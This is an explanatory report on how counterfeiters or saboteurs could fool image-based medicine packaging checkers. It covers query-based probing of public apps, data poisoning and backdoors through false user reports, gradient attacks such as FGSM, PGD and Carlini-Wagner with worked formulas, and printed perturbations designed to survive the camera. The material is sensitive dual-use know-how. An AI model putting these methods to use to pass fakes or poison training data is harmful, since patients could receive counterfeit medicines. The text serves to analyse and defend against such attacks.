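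A saboteur could be a competitor, or a counterfeiter who wants pharmacies to give up on the tool. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Counterfeit Prevention Systems Utilizing Physically Unclonable Surface Features*, Nakra, Rashid and colleagues (2025) consider the counterfeiter's motive in a hypothetical medicine supply chain. Their saboteur, such as a factory worker, can handle the packaging but knows nothing about the technology. They tested what such a person could do to a system that compares a carton's paper fingerprint with a stored record.

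Before any damage, the average correlation between a patch of paper and its own record was 0.46. It fell to 0.20 when ballpoint scribbles covered 5% of the surface, and to 0.09 when they covered 25%. Crumpling the paper and then ironing it flat reduced it to 0.03. Elsewhere in the paper, Nakra and colleagues count a correlation of 0.3 or more as a match, so by that standard even scribbles over 5% of the surface would make a genuine pack fail. They tried each kind of damage on only two sheets. A CNN that examines logos and layout would probably tolerate a pen mark better than a comparison of paper fibres does. Sabotage should be about equally hard to prove in both cases, because a carton scuffed on purpose looks like one scuffed in transit.

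### What a public app gives away

Anyone can use a public checking app, which makes it useful to patients but also lets counterfeiters test their packaging. The server can't distinguish a patient's photograph of a suspicious box from a counterfeiter's photograph of a freshly printed sample. The counterfeiter can read the verdict, change the design and try again before paying for the full print run. This takes no knowledge of neural networks. It may produce only a better copy rather than an adversarial pattern, but in either case the patient gets a fake that passes the check.

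A reply of "genuine" or "counterfeit" tells the counterfeiter only which side of the threshold the picture fell on, while a score also shows whether the latest change helped. Nakra and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated forgeries of paper fingerprints. Their forger altered the data that the app sent to the server and kept only the changes that raised the returned similarity score. When the forger also had scans of similar paper to learn from, the attack reached the matching threshold on one test sheet within 2,000 attempts, without the genuine paper.

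These forgeries existed only as data, and nobody has shown how to turn one into real paper, so a forger would have to tamper with the checking app on the phone to use one. Images are easier to manipulate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is one reason to limit how many each user can send.

Counterfeiters can learn more from written explanations than from scores. Reasons like those Gemini gave for calling the lip tint fake help a customer judge whether the verdict is sound, but the counterfeiter could also use them to correct the next version.

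Developers of closed systems don't face this dilemma to the same degree. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) treats gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors as impractical, partly because companies don't design these systems for outsiders to query. A tool that only customs officers can use offers similar protection. An app that runs the whole model on the phone is at the other extreme, since everyone who installs it receives a copy of the weights.

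### False reports as training data

Manufacturers redesign packs and counterfeiters change their copies, so developers have to update their models. Photographs that users have reported as genuine or counterfeit would be a cheap source of new training data. But an attacker could also submit photographs with false labels to corrupt the model, which is called data poisoning.

The loss function from the first section shows how a small number of false reports could be enough. Suppose a new counterfeit design appears and the retraining set includes some photographs of it, a share $r$ of which carry the label "genuine". Suppose also that the network can distinguish this design from other packs but can't distinguish the honest reports from the false ones. It will then give all the photographs of the design roughly the same score, $p$, and their average loss is

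$$L(p)=-\left[\,r\ln p+(1-r)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

The slope of this function is $-r/p+(1-r)/(1-p)$. It is zero when $p=r$, where the loss is lowest. With 40 honest reports and 60 false ones, training pushes the score towards 0.6, and the counterfeit passes a threshold of 0.5. The attacker only has to outnumber the honest reports about that one counterfeit. The 60 photographs in this example would be about 0.3% of a training set the size of Cypheme's.

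Real training would follow this calculation only roughly, because the same weights also have to fit every other pack. But the calculation agrees with the NIST report, which says that attacking a subpopulation (a group of inputs with shared features) takes a number of poisoned samples proportional to the group's size. Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Monitoring accuracy can reveal poisoning that damages the whole model, but this attack would barely change overall accuracy.

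Poisoning can also cause false rejects if the attacker reports genuine packs as counterfeit. In research published in 2008, Nelson and colleagues used a similar attack on a spam filter. They trained it on emails that were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then blocked more legitimate messages.

A backdoor attack can work even when the training labels are correct. A distributor might submit many photographs of genuine packs that all carry the same small mark. If the network learns to associate the mark with authenticity, the distributor can later add it to counterfeits. An expert checking the submitted packs would find them genuine. Such attacks usually need more poisoned samples than attacks with false labels, and the attacker has to control images both during training and afterwards. Of the four attackers, the distributor is best placed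 to do both.

Developers can block the simplest form of data poisoning by keeping user reports out of the training data until someone has examined the physical pack. The attacker can then choose which photographs to submit but not their labels. Lacoste's experts did this kind of labelling for Cypheme. A charity that runs a free app for dozens of manufacturers' products would find it much harder to arrange.

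### Do real criminals compute gradients?

Some researchers doubt that criminals use adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues argued from hypothetical cases, such as attacks on stop signs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed image software. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at technology companies, added evidence from deployed systems. They argue that real attackers rely on simple tactics, which is why companies haven't made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

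One of their cases is a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals use to steal passwords. The detector referred pages to human analysts when it was uncertain. According to the NIST report's summary, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of the referred pages, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

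That sample would miss the most successful attacks, because a page would never have reached the analysts if a computed perturbation had made the detector confident that it was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test of seven detectors, most of which compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands. It used 451,514 real phishing pages. Even on pages imitating brands they had learned, six of the detectors missed an average of 38.6%. The researchers examined 6,000 missed pages by hand and identified 13 types of logo manipulation, including removing the logo, recolouring it and changing its font. They then applied these changes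 to the logos of 110 brands, and separately altered logos with five standard methods for computing perturbations.

The results for a detector called Phishpedia, on pages with lookalike web addresses, show how much the effects varied:

| Change to the logo | Pages flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Rotated | 65.9% |
| Computed perturbation (all five methods) | 58.8% |
| Upper or lower case switched | 35.6% |
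| Blurred | 32.2% |
| Recoloured | 17.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% |

Recolouring a logo takes a few seconds and worked far better than the computed changes. The comparison puts the computed changes at some disadvantage, because Ji and colleagues designed them on one model and tested them on others. An attacker with a copy of Phishpedia could probably have computed more effective ones. The researchers also had no user study of how many of the simple changes a victim would notice.

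It is hard to tell from a phishing page that a detector missed whether anyone meant to fool the software. The most common visible difference in the pages Phishpedia missed was an outdated logo (19.4%), and a phisher could easily have copied an old page without thinking about detectors. Ji and colleagues at one point describe the five computed perturbations as "observed in real phishing attacks", but they explain in their methods section that they created these themselves. The real pages are therefore evidence that simple manipulations occur, but they do not show whether anyone used gradients.

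The comparison has a more basic problem for medicines, because a phishing detector raises an alarm when a page resembles a known brand but has the wrong address, whereas a packaging checker raises one when a pack differs from the genuine one. A phisher therefore succeeds by making the logo unrecognisable to the software, but removing or recolouring the logo on a counterfeit carton would make it more likely to fail the check. Most of the tricks in the table would suit a saboteur, or an online seller who wants to hide a brand from a marketplace's filter, but they wouldn't help the printer. The printer's cheap options are to make a better copy, refill an original or test packs repeatedly with a public app.

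Those trials also weaken the objection that criminals don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best result and repeats. This is much the same strategy as computing gradients, but it chooses the changes less efficiently. Even if criminals don't compute gradients, a developer still has to protect the checker against trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common, and withholding the exact score is one of these defences.

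None of these works documents a counterfeiter designing a medicine pack, or any other physical product, to fool an image model. The real-world cases in the NIST report concern face recognition, phishing pages and malware. In the closest case, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

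The lack of a known attack on medicine detection is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a counterfeit that fools the software raises no alarm. Investigators would have to catch it some other way and then ask why the app had passed it.

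## How small pixel changes alter a classifier's answer

Someone who controls the image file can make an app pass a counterfeit by changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice. These changes can push the classifier's score over the threshold, mostly because their small effects add up across many pixels. An investigator who later examines the photograph may find nothing odd in it.

### Why tiny changes add up

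The effect is easiest to see in a checker with a single layer. Suppose it shrinks every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, and rescales the resulting 150,528 inputs to lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get $z$, and converts $z$ to a score with the formula from the first section. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. A photograph of a counterfeit carton gives $z=-1$, a score of 27% for "genuine", so the carton fails.

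An attacker who knows the weights now moves every input by 2 of the 255 grey levels, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds only about eight millionths to $z$, but together they add

$$150{,}528\times 0.001\times\frac{2}{255}\approx 1.18 .$$

So $z$ rises to 0.18, the score rises to about 54%, and the carton passes.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about half push $z$ up and half push it down. The net change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and here it is typically 0.003. A checker can therefore work well with a noisy phone camera and still be easy to attack.

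Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$. They tried the attack on such a model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Those images have only 784 pixels, so each pixel had to move by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see a change that large, although they can still read the digit.

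Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on images with random noise makes a network less vulnerable to adversarial examples. A network trained on clean digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, while two networks trained on digits with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

The size of the change an attacker needs depends on where the score starts. For a linear model, a formula in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) implies that each input has to move by the distance to the threshold divided by the sum of all the weight sizes. In the example, that is 1/150.5, or about 1.7 grey levels. A cruder fake with a score of 1% starts at $z=-4.6$ and needs 7.8 levels. Because a better copy needs a smaller change, a counterfeiter can combine good printing with a computed pattern. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the change needed for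 the original fake from 1.7 levels to 5.4, but it would also cause more false rejects.

Real networks also differ in how easily their correct answers can be overturned. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2023) includes a photograph of a tiger shark that two well-known CNNs, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet, both identified correctly. ResNet-34's confidence was 0.91 and GoogLeNet's was 0.35, so GoogLeNet's answer was probably easier to overturn.

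### Where a real network departs from the sum

Most CNNs set negative results to zero between layers, so a filter's response can switch on or off as the pixels change. The gradient at the original picture is therefore a reliable guide only for small changes, and a larger change may raise the score less than the gradient predicts.

Pixel values also have limits. An attacker can't brighten part of a photograph that glare has already turned pure white. If 30% of the inputs in the example were at their maximum and half of those needed to rise, the shift would fall from 1.18 to about 1.00, barely enough to reach the threshold.

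Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are too linear to resist small adversarial changes, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested part of this claim on 1,000 images from each of two collections of small pictures. They moved gradually from each original to an adversarial version and recorded the network's output for the wrong class, before its conversion to a score. The output rose in nearly a straight line (the correlation was above 0.9). This supports the linear explanation, but only along paths they already knew would succeed, which an attacker starting from the original image would still have to find.

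A server may crop, straighten and shrink an uploaded photograph before the network processes it, which complicates the attack. Shrinking an image from 4,000 pixels across to 224 merges about 18 neighbouring pixels in each row into one, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel largely cancels out. An attacker who knows the resizing method can allow for this, because averaging is itself a weighted sum. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess the method or spread each change over a wider area.

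Image files store whole grey levels, but the attack calculation produces fractions, so rounding can undo the smallest changes. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and, when this made an attack fail, adjusted one pixel at a time until it worked again. They made Inception v3, a large image classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change of at most one grey level.

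### Three ways to compute the change

The fast gradient sign method, from the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the true label, $L$ the training loss and ε the perturbation budget. The pixel gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss, and the sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. For a counterfeit, the loss rises as the "genuine" score rises, so this step makes the fake look more genuine to the model. In the linear example, the gradient has the same signs as the weights, so the formula gives exactly the change worked out above. In the best-known demonstration, which used a budget of about one grey level, GoogLeNet recognised a photograph of a panda but confidently classified the altered copy as a gibbon (Wiyatno,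 Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

One step can overshoot or miss where the network bends. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big)\Big).$$

The picture after $k$ steps is $x_k$, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. The attack is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the search as the attacker's side of a contest in which the developer trains the network to keep the worst-case loss low. The search can get stuck at a local maximum,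 so testers often repeat it from several random starting points.

Both methods fix the budget and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces the answer the attacker wants. Their main attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

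while keeping every pixel of $x+\delta$ within its valid range. The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it penalises a few large changes more than many small ones. $Z_i$ is the network's output for class $i$ before its conversion to a score, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants, here "genuine". The function $f$ falls as "genuine" pulls ahead of its strongest rival and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. The constant $c$ sets the balance. If it is too small, the search leaves the picture almost alone, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. To pass a checker whose threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the attacker would set κ to about 2.2.

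The choice of $f$ matters when testing a checker. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions, and the worst, based on the usual cross-entropy loss, needed changes about three times as large as the best. Near an image that the network classifies very confidently, the score curve is almost flat, so the gradient is tiny. For one of the weaker versions, the gradient was roughly half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial one.

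A checker with scores very close to 0 or 1 can appear robust because the test attack had almost no gradient to follow. Defensive distillation, a training method, appeared robust for a similar reason. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image tested.

### Attacking without the weights

All three formulas need the gradient, which an outsider can't compute without the model's weights. One solution is transfer from a substitute model, as described earlier. The linear example gives a rough idea of how good the substitute has to be. Suppose its weights have the right sign for a share $a$ of the inputs. Those inputs push the real score up, the others push it down, and the shift shrinks to $1.18\times(2a-1)$.

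| Signs the substitute gets right | Shift from 2 grey levels | Grey levels needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.18 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the change only has to be large enough and point partly in the right direction. A mediocre substitute can therefore be enough if the attacker is willing to make a larger change. Image networks have more complicated gradients, but the principle is the same.

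Starting from a public network, as Cypheme's engineers and Edegbe and Tone did, may make attacks transfer more easily. Retraining often alters the early filters less than the final layers. If a counterfeiter retrains the same public network on photographs of the same medicine, the two models may share many filters, and their gradients should agree more often than those of two networks trained from scratch. Public networks save developers enough data and money to remain worth using, but a developer who uses one has reason to keep its identity secret and to include a substitute built from it when testing the checker.

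The other solution is to query the real model. If the app returns a score, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it, and compare the two scores to estimate one entry of the gradient. For 150,528 inputs, that takes about 300,000 queries. In the linear example, moving one input by 2 grey levels also changes the score by less than two millionths, which is too small to show up in an app that displays whole percentages. Practical methods change many pixels at once and keep the combinations that help, which is how attacks can succeed within the roughly 1,000 queries that the NIST report describes.

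When the app returns only a verdict, the attacker can start with a photograph of a genuine pack, which passes. The attacker alters it little by little to look more like a photograph of the counterfeit, checking at each step that it still passes. The final image is almost the same as the counterfeit photograph but remains on the "genuine" side of the classifier's decision boundary. Wiyatno and colleagues list this boundary attack alongside methods that estimate gradients from scores.

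### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why training produces networks with this weakness. An early idea was that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets, scattered so finely that one lies close to almost any normal image. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the objection that this doesn't explain why a classifier would behave that way. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if you keep moving a picture in an adversarial direction, the answer stays wrong over a wide range, which wouldn't happen in a tiny pocket. Isolated pockets also don't easily explain why different networks fail on the same images.

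Their explanation is that networks behave almost linearly and that different networks learn similar weights from similar data. To test it, they computed adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear model were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With a strongly non-linear model, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned, the figure was 54.3%. That model also made many errors on adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. The researchers couldn't train deeper models of this type to be both accurate and resistant.

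*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but proposed an alternative. A higher-resolution checker isn't automatically easier to attack, although this is a supposed consequence of the linear explanation. If a developer doubles the width and height of the checker's input, there are four times as many pixels, but each detail of the carton also covers four times as many. The model can then give the same score with weights a quarter of the size, so their total is unchanged and 2 grey levels still add 1.18. The higher-resolution checker may also pick up printing flaws that a smaller picture loses.

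Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation, which partly blames the data. Images contain features that predict the label but that small changes can destroy, and a network uses them because they improve its accuracy. People don't notice these features, so the network's mistakes look absurd to them. A packaging checker might learn, for example, that counterfeits of one brand have a slightly coarser dot pattern in the blue areas. An attacker who smooths those dots in the image file removes real evidence that the product is counterfeit.

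The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how small contributions add up and the other why the weights have the values they do. If the weakness comes only from near-linear behaviour, a defence might remove it through better design without making the checker less accurate. But if it comes from features that are useful but fragile, making the network ignore them will make the checker somewhat less accurate. For packaging, those features may include the faint printing differences mentioned earlier.

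### An attack on logo recognition

The closest published experiment to a packaging attack concerns phishing detectors that recognise brands by their logos. In *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) made small changes to logos so that the detectors no longer recognised them.

They collected 28,263 logo images for 181 brands that phishers often imitate, plus 2,045 images of other brands' logos that the software should ignore. Starting from publicly available networks, they built four recognisers. Two were Siamese networks, which use a CNN to convert a logo into a list of numbers and compare that list with those of stored logos. One of these was modified to resist attacks. The other two, ViT and Swin, were vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and learn how strongly each square should influence the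 others.

Lee and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce the changes instead of computing them separately for each logo. During training, the generator added a faint pattern to each logo, and one of the recognisers scored the result. The training program adjusted the generator until the recogniser's confidence fell for every brand. A trained generator took about 0.7 seconds per logo. Training a generator to evade the recogniser it was trained against 90% of the time took eight minutes for the Siamese network and over twelve hours for ViT.

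The researchers set each recogniser's threshold so that it would mistake 0.1% of other logos for a protected brand. When they tested a generator on the recogniser used to train it, more than 95% of the altered logos escaped recognition. The generator trained on ViT also transferred well, with evasion rates between 42% and 95% across the four recognisers and the Siamese networks at the lower end. The paper's abstract mentions the 95% alongside an attacker who has no knowledge of the detector, but 42% is the safer figure for that attacker.

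Even the 42% may somewhat overstate the attack's success. The generators learned from the same collection of logos as the recognisers, whereas a real attacker would have to assemble a separate one. The evasion rate also includes logos that a recogniser would have missed without any attack. The thresholds are imprecise because 0.1% of 2,045 images is only two images. The computed changes that Ji and colleagues tested on complete detectors had a much smaller effect, but those were general-purpose attacks, whereas Lee's generator was trained specifically on logo recognition.

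Lee and colleagues also asked thirty students to rate the similarity of pairs of logos from 1 (different) to 5 (similar), allowing five seconds per pair. For identical pairs, 95% of the ratings were 4 or 5. For pairs of an original and an altered logo, 66% were 4 or 5, and 10% were 1 or 2. The changes were therefore subtle but sometimes noticeable. A side-by-side comparison is a stricter test than real life, where a victim sees only the altered logo.

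A larger survey of 287 online workers is hard to use. The paper reports average ratings below 3 and concludes that people found the logos similar, but on its scale a rating below 3 means the logos looked different.

Retraining ViT on altered logos cut the evasion rate to below 20%. The researchers then trained new generators against the retrained versions, and the rate rose again, to between 60% and 90%.

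Like the other phishing evidence, this result only partly applies to medicines because of the direction of the attack. Lee and colleagues made a brand harder to recognise and deliberately did not test whether an unknown logo could pass as a protected one. This matters less for a two-class checker, where the only wrong answer for a counterfeit is "genuine". If the system compares a scan against a stored reference, the attacker has to make the scan more similar to one specific pack, and the 42% figure is little guide to how often that would work. The result applies most directly to a seller who wants to hide a restricted drug from a marketplace's filter.

 

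Such a seller might not bother with a generator. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) counts 25 pages with a restyled company name, 23 with a blurred logo and 11 with a stretched logo among the 100 evasive phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues described.

### Transformers and chat models

The logo experiment produced mixed evidence on whether newer kinds of model resist attacks better. Averaged across all generators, ViT was the hardest recogniser to fool. But its own generator fooled it almost every time, and was also the most effective against the other models. At the strict threshold, both transformers recognised fewer unaltered logos than the Siamese networks, by about six percentage points for ViT and twelve for Swin. The models also differed in size, original training data and how they reached a decision, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of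 the transformer design.

There is no obvious reason for transformers to be immune to small pixel changes, since they also add up many weighted inputs and anyone with the weights can compute a gradient for every pixel. These results date from 2023, though, and provide little evidence of how resistant the image models of 2026 are.

The same reasoning applies to vision-language models such as Gemini. These models convert a picture into numbers before they generate text, so someone with the weights could calculate how each pixel affects the probability of the word "authentic". Gemini's weights are not public, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer or queries. A chat model can also compare several photographs and read the batch number, and an attacker might have to defeat each check. Grover Lab's trial did not include deliberately altered photographs, and there appears to be no published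 attack of this kind on a chat model that judges medicine packs.

### When a digital attack applies to medicines

A purely digital attack requires control over the file that the software receives. Sellers have that control when they upload photographs to a marketplace listing or submit a saved picture through a web form or app, and distributors have it when they email photographs to an inspector. The platform may still shrink and recompress the image, in which case the attack works only if the pixel changes survive that processing.

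Altering a photograph of a counterfeit pack has an advantage over borrowing one of genuine stock when the platform requires proof that the seller has the pack, such as a slip of paper with today's date beside the carton. A saboteur could also alter photographs of genuine packs so that the tool flags them, then send the results to a regulator as evidence against the manufacturer.

The attack doesn't carry over to a pack that an inspector photographs. The attacker computed each change for one exact grid of pixels, and a new photograph has a different angle, distance, light and sensor noise. In the linear example, if the weights vary randomly from pixel to pixel, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel leaves only about half the signs correct, and the gain of 1.18 disappears. Neighbouring pixels in a real CNN often have related effects, so some of the gain might remain after a small shift.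 To fool a classifier that receives the inspector's own photographs, a counterfeiter needs a coarser pattern designed to work across many photographs.

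## Printed changes that survive the camera

Many of the faint changes that fool a classifier in an image file are lost when someone prints them on a carton and an inspector photographs it. Researchers have still fooled image models with printed pages, stickers and coloured lamps, mostly by making larger changes or by designing each change to work across many photographs.

### What ink and a lens remove

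A screen can show 256 levels of each colour, but a press has only a few inks and makes lighter shades by leaving gaps between dots. If a press builds each shade from a cell of 8 by 8 dots, the cell can hold 0 to 64 dots and so show 65 shades, about 4 grey levels apart. A computed change of 2 grey levels will then either disappear or double. Real presses use better dot patterns, but ink also spreads into the gaps and darkens the shade, and the inks cannot reproduce some screen colours.

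Photographing a printed change removes more of its detail. The lens blurs neighbouring dots together, a tilted phone stretches the pattern, glare turns parts of the picture white, and the sensor adds noise. The phone then compresses the image, which discards fine detail that people rarely miss. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 physical attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. They attribute most researchers' focus on digital attacks to distortion, changing light and the limits of cameras.

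*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an early experiment that measured how much of an attack survives printing and photography. The researchers altered photographs of everyday things to fool Inception v3, the classifier that Carlini and Wagner also attacked. They printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the photographs, much as a packaging checker aligns a carton. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images.

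The table gives the share of pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 16 grey levels.

| How they computed the change | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards one chosen wrong answer | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

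The attack that worked best on image files was the weakest in print. It takes many small steps to produce a fine pattern that fits the network closely but depends on exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. The single-step attack produces a cruder pattern, and its effect barely changed in print. With only 102 images per test, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 1% and 60% is far too large to be.

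High confidence on the digital file also did not reliably predict success in print. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with images whose altered versions had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. With the third method, printing and photographing the images undid 87.5% of these attacks, compared with 72.2% of the successful attacks on randomly chosen images. A counterfeiter may therefore find that a pattern that works on screen fails when printed.

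Kurakin and colleagues applied each distortion separately to 1,000 images to find out which ones undid the attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks from the first two methods and fewer than 20% of those from the third. Blur, noise and compression undid up to 80–90% of the many-step attacks. Brighter lighting therefore does little to protect a packaging checker. Blurring the picture would help more, but would also remove some of the fine printing flaws that reveal a counterfeit.

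### Designing a change for many photographs

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to prepare their patterns for the camera. Later attackers simulate the camera while they compute the change, with a method called expectation over transformation. Ferreira and Barni (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Printer Source Attribution Classifiers in the Physical Domain*, credit it to Athalye and colleagues. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for

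$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L\big(t(x+\delta),\,y\big)\big].$$

Here $t$ is one set of capture conditions, such as a dim lamp and a slight tilt, $T$ is the collection the attacker's program draws from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The program applies each set of conditions to the altered picture, measures the classifier's loss, and adjusts the alteration to raise the average loss.

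Suppose a counterfeit carton passes if its score $z$ rises by at least 0.6, and the attacker has two candidate patterns.

| | Daylight | Warm lamp | Fluorescent tube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.57 |
| Change B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

An attacker who tested only in daylight would choose A, which fails under the other two lights. B passes under all three and has the higher average, so an attacker using the formula would choose B.

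However, an attack can have a high average score and still fail under some conditions. If A raised the score by 3.0 in daylight, its average would be 0.90 and it would rank higher under the formula, although it would still pass under only one light. An attacker can avoid this by limiting how much any one photograph contributes, as κ does in Carlini and Wagner's formula. Someone testing a checker should therefore count how often an attack passes under each condition.

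The linear checker from the previous section shows how much larger a printed change must be to work wherever the carton lands in the photograph. Its weights are 0.001 or −0.001, chosen at random for each pixel. Suppose the carton can land in any of nine positions, a 3 by 3 grid with steps of one pixel. Averaging the attack over these positions has the same effect as attacking a checker in which each weight is the average of nine neighbouring weights. Positive and negative weights partly cancel, so the averages are only about 27% as large as the original weights. A change of 2 grey levels now raises the score by 0.32 in every position, whereas the original attack raised it by 1.18 in one position and almost nothing in the other eight. The attacker therefore needs a change of about 6.2 grey levels to pass in all nine positions, compared with 1.7 to pass in one.

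Neighbouring weights in a real CNN tend to be more alike, so the drawback should be smaller. The simulated conditions also have to resemble the real ones, because a pattern designed for three kinds of lamp may fail under a fourth.

### When reprinting restores the evidence

Ferreira and Barni, at the University of Siena, studied software that identifies which of 12 laser printers produced a page. A CNN predicts the printer from each of the ten most detailed squares of a scan, and the software combines these predictions by vote. The CNN relies on traces the printer leaves, such as noise and the texture of its dots. A packaging checker could use similar traces to detect a carton from the wrong press.

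In the Siena experiments, the attacker scans a printed page, computes a change that hides the printer's traces, and prints the altered page on the same machine, which adds the traces again. A counterfeiter would have the same problem, because they would have to print any altered artwork on the press whose traces identify the counterfeit.

Ferreira and Barni had trained the original classifier on pages printed once, and simply reprinting a page, with no computed change, produced error rates above 70%. They then retrained it with 200 reprinted pages, each labelled with the printer that made the second print. Its accuracy on ordinary pages rose from 95.8% to 97.1%, and reprinting alone lost most of its effect.

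They tested computed attacks on the retrained classifier with 100 images. Two standard gradient attacks fooled it on every square while the images were still digital, but after reprinting they changed fewer than 10% of the final votes. Expectation over transformation, which simulated changes in zoom, brightness and noise, succeeded on 39%. This attack was allowed to make only very small changes to the images, partly because a larger change could lead the software to examine different squares.

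Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, attacked the same retrained classifier with a better simulation. They trained two generative networks on digital images and scans of their prints to imitate what one printer and scanner do to a picture, then included these networks among the simulated conditions. The table shows their results for one family of gradient attacks on 20 documents. The typical size of the change follows from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

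| Attack | Typical change | Squares fooled before reprinting | Most detailed squares fooled after reprinting | Documents fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack alone | 4 grey levels | 100% | 15.5% | 2 of 20 |
| With ordinary simulated conditions | 25 grey levels | 96% | 33.5% | 5 of 20 |
| With simulated printing and scanning added | 56 grey levels | 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 20 |

A second family of attacks fooled the detector on 2, 4 and 13 documents. Purnekar and colleagues credit the simulation for the improvement, and a better model of the printer probably helped. But the changes also became more than twice as large, and no run tested the larger changes under the ordinary conditions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

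A typical change of 56 grey levels is plainly visible. Retraining didn't stop a determined attacker, but the only attacks that usually succeeded against the retrained classifier were ones a person would notice. This gives some protection for medicine packs, because people handle them, but much less when a scanner is unattended.

The attacker in the Siena tests also had an easier goal than a counterfeiter would. An attack succeeded if the software attributed the print to any of the other 11 printers, whereas a counterfeiter needs the software to attribute the carton to the genuine manufacturer's press.

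Purnekar and colleagues also tried their method on a detector that finds number plates in photographs of cars, which is closer to a phone app. They altered only the plate, printed the whole scene, laid the print flat on a table and photographed it by hand from directly above. With ordinary simulated conditions, 11 of 19 printed attacks hid the plate from the detector, rising to 14 of 19 with simulated printing added. The difference is only three pictures, and the second attack had three times the budget, although its average change was only about a fifth larger.

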